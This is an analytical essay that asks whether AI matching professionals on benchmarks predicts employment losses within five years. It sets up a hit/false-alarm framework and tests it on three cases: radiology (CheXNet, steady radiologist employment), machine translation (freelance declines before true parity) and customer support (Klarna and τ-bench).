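For the three cases here, the threshold is the first published test on which AI matched people who do the work for a living. The outcome is employment at least 10% lower than if it had grown as fast as in comparable occupations. The outcome must occur within five years of the test. That is roughly the length of a radiologist's specialist training, so a forecast over that period would be useful to someone choosing a career. Other values would be defensible if the forecaster chose them before seeing the result.

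Every occupation then falls into one of four groups:

| | Employment fell behind within five years | Employment kept up |
|---|---|---|
| AI passed the threshold first | Hit | False alarm |
| AI did not pass it | Miss | Correct silence |

The hits mean little without the bottom row. The indicator is informative only if employment falls behind more often after AI passes the threshold than it does otherwise:

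lift = [hits / (hits + false alarms)] / [misses / (misses + correct silences)]

Suppose AI passes the threshold in 20 occupations and employment falls behind in eight of them, or 40%. If employment also falls behind in 32 of 80 other occupations, or 40%, the lift (the ratio of the two rates) is 1 and the benchmark has not helped the forecaster. If it falls behind in only eight of the 80, or 10%, the lift is 4. Software developers would count more against the benchmark as a predictor than for it, because their job openings fell before models could fix much code.

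### Radiology

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would do better within five years, or ten at most. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) reported that its image classifier detected pneumonia better than the average radiologist.

In a test of CheXNet, a model that detects pneumonia, four Stanford radiologists and the model labeled 420 chest X-rays, and each was scored on agreement with the others' labels. The measure was F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases found. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, a statistically significant difference, though one radiologist scored 0.442. All the scores are low because the radiologists often disagreed with each other. The test also left out patients' histories and side-view X-rays, and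 up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require the side view.

If CheXNet counts as passing the threshold in 2017, an effect on employment should have appeared by 2022. But according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, the number of practising US radiologists rose from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, and from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 people. The number of residency positions, the entry-level jobs, rose by a third between 2010 and 2025.

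Radiologists' pay and workload rose too. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports average pay of $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and a 25% rise in caseloads between 2018 and early 2025. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa) gives a lower average of $520,000, up 48% from 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that decade, so the real increase was closer to a tenth. Some of the increase probably paid for extra work, since *Radiologist burnout* describes radiologists reading more scans to maintain their income as payment rates fell.

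Radiology is therefore a false alarm on this test. Hiring, hours and pay all rose, so none of the usual early signs of displacement appeared either. Reports of staff shortages need some care, because the 600 missing workers in the headline of Jones (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, are imaging technologists, who operate the scanners. Their shortage is a sign of demand for scans, but it isn't direct evidence about the doctors who read them.

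#### Why radiologists kept their jobs

One reason is that models did worse in hospitals than on tests. Mousa reports that a model's performance can drop by up to 20 percentage points on data from a hospital other than the one where it was developed. Computer-aided mammography had the same problem years earlier. It improved accuracy in trials, and by 2010 clinicians used it on about 74% of US mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 screening mammograms, clinics that adopted it did 20% more biopsies and did not find more cancers.

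Rules and insurance also keep a doctor involved. The US Food and Drug Administration requires much stronger evidence for software that works without a physician than for software that assists one, and many malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses made by software alone. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, a requirement that a better model would not remove.

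The share of a radiologist's job that consists of reading scans is less clear than people on either side suggest. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, averages two studies and gets 66.7% for performing and interpreting scans combined. Both figures come mostly from hospitals, and radiologists who work remotely may do little besides read scans.

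If AI halved the time spent on this work, radiologists would need 18% fewer hours per scan using the first figure and 33% fewer using the second. If the number of scans also rose by 25%, total hours would rise slightly in the first case and fall by 17% in the second.

Demand for scans has grown quickly enough so far. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists read scans faster, and doctors responded by ordering many more of them.

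Growth in imaging may not always offset the time AI saves radiologists. Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist who also worked on CheXNet, estimated the effect of 15 uses of AI on each part of the job and projects a 33% fall in radiologists' hours within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%. Langlotz expects growth in imaging to more than make up for this, but offsetting a 33% fall would take 49% more work. Langlotz's own figure for complex scans such as CT and MRI is a near doubling in ten years, or about 40% in five. If caseloads grew at their slower post-2018 rate, they would rise by only about 17% in five years, and total hours would fall by about a fifth.

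Langlotz says the projected savings are at the upper end of what is likely, since few organisations will adopt every tool, and many of the inputs are personal judgements. At the low end of the range, even the slower growth in demand would offset the 14% fall. Radiologists' experience since 2017 is good evidence that AI's success on one narrow test did not displace them, but it does not guarantee that demand will grow faster than AI reduces their work over the next five years.

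### Translation

In March 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. Bilingual crowd workers rated human and machine translations from 0 to 100, and *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the two sets of ratings. This definition is generous, because a small or noisy test can easily miss a real difference. The team did not claim that the result would hold for other languages or kinds of text.

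Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, retested the same translations with professional translators as judges. They asked which version better conveyed the meaning of the original, first for single sentences and then for whole articles:

| Text shown to the judges | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
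|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

The preference on single sentences was not statistically significant, but the preference for human translations of whole articles was. In one article, for example, the system translated the name of a Hong Kong festival as "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. Each sentence reads passably alone, but someone reading both would think there were two festivals.

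#### Jobs, earnings and the work itself

Translators lost work to software that professionals would not have considered their equal. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the US after Google Translate became available as an app in 2010. Translator employment did worse where people used the app more, and demand for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German skills fell in other occupations too. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) puts the effect at about 28,000 fewer translator positions, mostly jobs that were never created rather than dismissals. Places where people use Google Translate heavily may differ in other ways, though the researchers tried to rule this out with several statistical checks.

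Freelancers' earnings changed more abruptly. In *AI and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) followed workers on a large freelance platform from May 2022 to October 2023 and compared changes in the most affected groups with changes in others over the same months. After ChatGPT's release, translators' work and earnings fell significantly, while web developers did more work and earned more.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence (2025)* describes a study of writing-related freelance services in which the most exposed freelancers had 2% fewer jobs per month after ChatGPT's release and earned 5% less. In another study, demand for writing and translation fell faster than the number of freelancers offering it, leaving less work for each one who remained. A count of active translators would have understated the fall in demand.

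The jobs that remained also changed. Translators interviewed for *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI (2026)* describe clients who treat machine output as nearly finished and hire a person only to correct it. Official statistics would still count that person as an employed translator.

#### An inflection point

Qiao and colleagues explain the opposite results for translators and web developers with a model of competing freelancers. In the model, AI makes each worker more productive but also takes away some of their customers. The productivity gain is larger while AI is weak, so every improvement helps workers until AI reaches an inflection point, which differs by occupation. After that, every improvement hurts them.

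The researchers tested this by adding 11 other freelance markets and comparing the effects of ChatGPT's first version with those of GPT-4. Some markets moved from gains to losses, but none moved from losses to gains, as the model predicts. The test is short, however, because it covers only two releases within a few months. The researchers also infer the inflection point from what happened to the workers, so a forecaster can't find it beforehand and can't tell whether a rise in scores will help or hurt workers in an occupation.

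#### Scoring translation

If the Microsoft result counts as passing the threshold, freelance earnings fell four years and eight months later, just inside the limit. This appears to be a correct prediction. The indicator also correctly predicted no loss for web developers, since the best model solved only about 2% of SWE-bench in 2023. However, the outcome chosen at the start was employment, which freelance earnings on one platform do not measure.

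The employment data fit this pattern less well. The study of Google Translate covers years from 2010 onwards, so some of the jobs may have been lost well before anyone claimed that machine translation had reached human parity. In that case, the test result would have come too late to predict at least some of the losses. Also, by the retest's stricter standard, the 2018 system had not passed the threshold.

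Translators lost work before AI matched professionals, probably because many customers never needed a professional translation. Someone who wants the gist of a web page will accept a worse translation that is free and instant. Waiting for AI to match professionals would therefore have meant warning translators too late. In radiology, AI met that threshold on one narrow task, but the job losses this suggested did not happen.

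### Customer support

In customer support, unlike in radiology, companies used AI for the work before researchers had a standard benchmark for it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at a software company that gradually introduced an AI assistant from 2020. The assistant suggested replies, and the agent decided whether to use them. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained the most, while the most experienced agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

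Those results could support either forecast. If new agents become productive sooner, a company needs fewer people to handle the same number of calls, but it can also hire people with less experience. The study measured the agents' output, so it could not show how many agents the company would eventually employ.

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two thirds of Klarna's customer chats in the assistant's first month. Klarna equated this to the work of 700 full-time agents. It had outsourced most of this work, so few of the 700 would have been on its own payroll. Klarna had also largely stopped hiring, and its workforce shrank mainly because it did not replace people who left.

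In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting human agents again. It kept the assistant, and later that year estimated that it was doing the work of more than 800 agents. Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course more completely in August 2025, when it withdrew 45 job cuts it had linked to a new voice bot, after the workers' union said call volumes were rising.

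These reversals show that managers can misjudge what a system is ready to do, but they are a poor guide to how often that happens, because news outlets are more likely to report on a company that rehires than on one that quietly lets its support team shrink. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found fewer young workers in some occupations, including customer service, after ChatGPT's release.

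The first widely used benchmark for customer service, τ-bench, appeared in June 2024, four months after Klarna's announcement. In each task, a model must help a simulated customer while following a company's rules, and GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 96.7% on the telecoms part of a newer version. Neither version has a standard score for human agents, so nobody can say when AI matched them. The simulations also leave out much of what made the real deployments difficult, such as upset customers, unusual cases and the cost of losing a customer.

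Customer support therefore has no clear result yet. If the 2025 score counts as passing the threshold, the five years run until 2030. But the first staffing changes came more than a year before that score, and adoption was an earlier signal than the benchmark, as it was in translation.

### Narrow systems and general agents

Some people think these cases are little guide to current AI because the older systems were narrow. Most radiology models look for one condition in one type of image, and Mousa points out that a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover even part of a day's work. A general agent could in principle read the patient's history, compare several scans, write the report and answer the referring doctor's questions. On this view, the five years would start only when a general system matched radiologists on a wide range of cases, rather than with CheXNet's success.

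*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested general AI models on 50 hard cases. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Within three months, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 57%, above the trainees, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. On a new set of 200 cases in 2026, the best general models nearly matched radiologists' accuracy. Some employers already want to act on such progress. The head of New York City's public hospitals said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" today, as quoted in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an AuntMinnie opinion piece that disputes the idea.

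The opposing argument is that much of what protected radiologists was unrelated to the software being narrow. A general agent faces the same insurers, payment rules and questions about who is responsible for a missed cancer. Approval may even be harder to get, because software that works alone has to refuse scans outside its competence. The 2026 test measured this by letting models answer "I don't know" and deducting points for confident mistakes. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Many models, including some trained specifically for medicine, tried to answer almost every case and were often confidently wrong.

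Translation is further evidence that a system need not be general to displace people. Google Translate could only translate, but it still seems to have led to job losses among translators, because its output was the product customers wanted and no law required a human to approve it. Whether a system can do every part of a job matters less when customers can buy the output on its own.

The older cases are therefore a reasonable guide to barriers such as licensing and liability, which a better model doesn't remove, but a poor guide to how much of an occupation's work a general agent could take over. Radiology in particular should not reassure people whose work requires no licence, who don't have to satisfy an insurer, and whose customers will accept a cheaper substitute.

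### Limits of three chosen cases

These three cases cannot show how often good test scores lead to job losses. They are famous examples, and radiology is famous largely because a confident prediction about it failed. Anyone who sets the thresholds and time limits now also knows roughly how the cases turned out, so those choices are less independent than they should be.

Three occupations are too few to estimate the hit rate precisely, even if they had been drawn at random. If one of the three were a hit, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1% to 91%. The cases also lack a proper comparison group, so they can't be used to fill in the bottom row of the table or estimate the lift. The web developers come from the same platform as the translators, but one comparison over 18 months is not enough.

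A real test would need many more occupations. If displacement occurred in 50% of occupations where AI had passed the threshold and 25% of those where it hadn't, a study would need about 58 occupations in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. In Mercor's map, only 208 occupations have even one task that benchmarks cover, and many of those benchmarks have no measured human score to use as a threshold.
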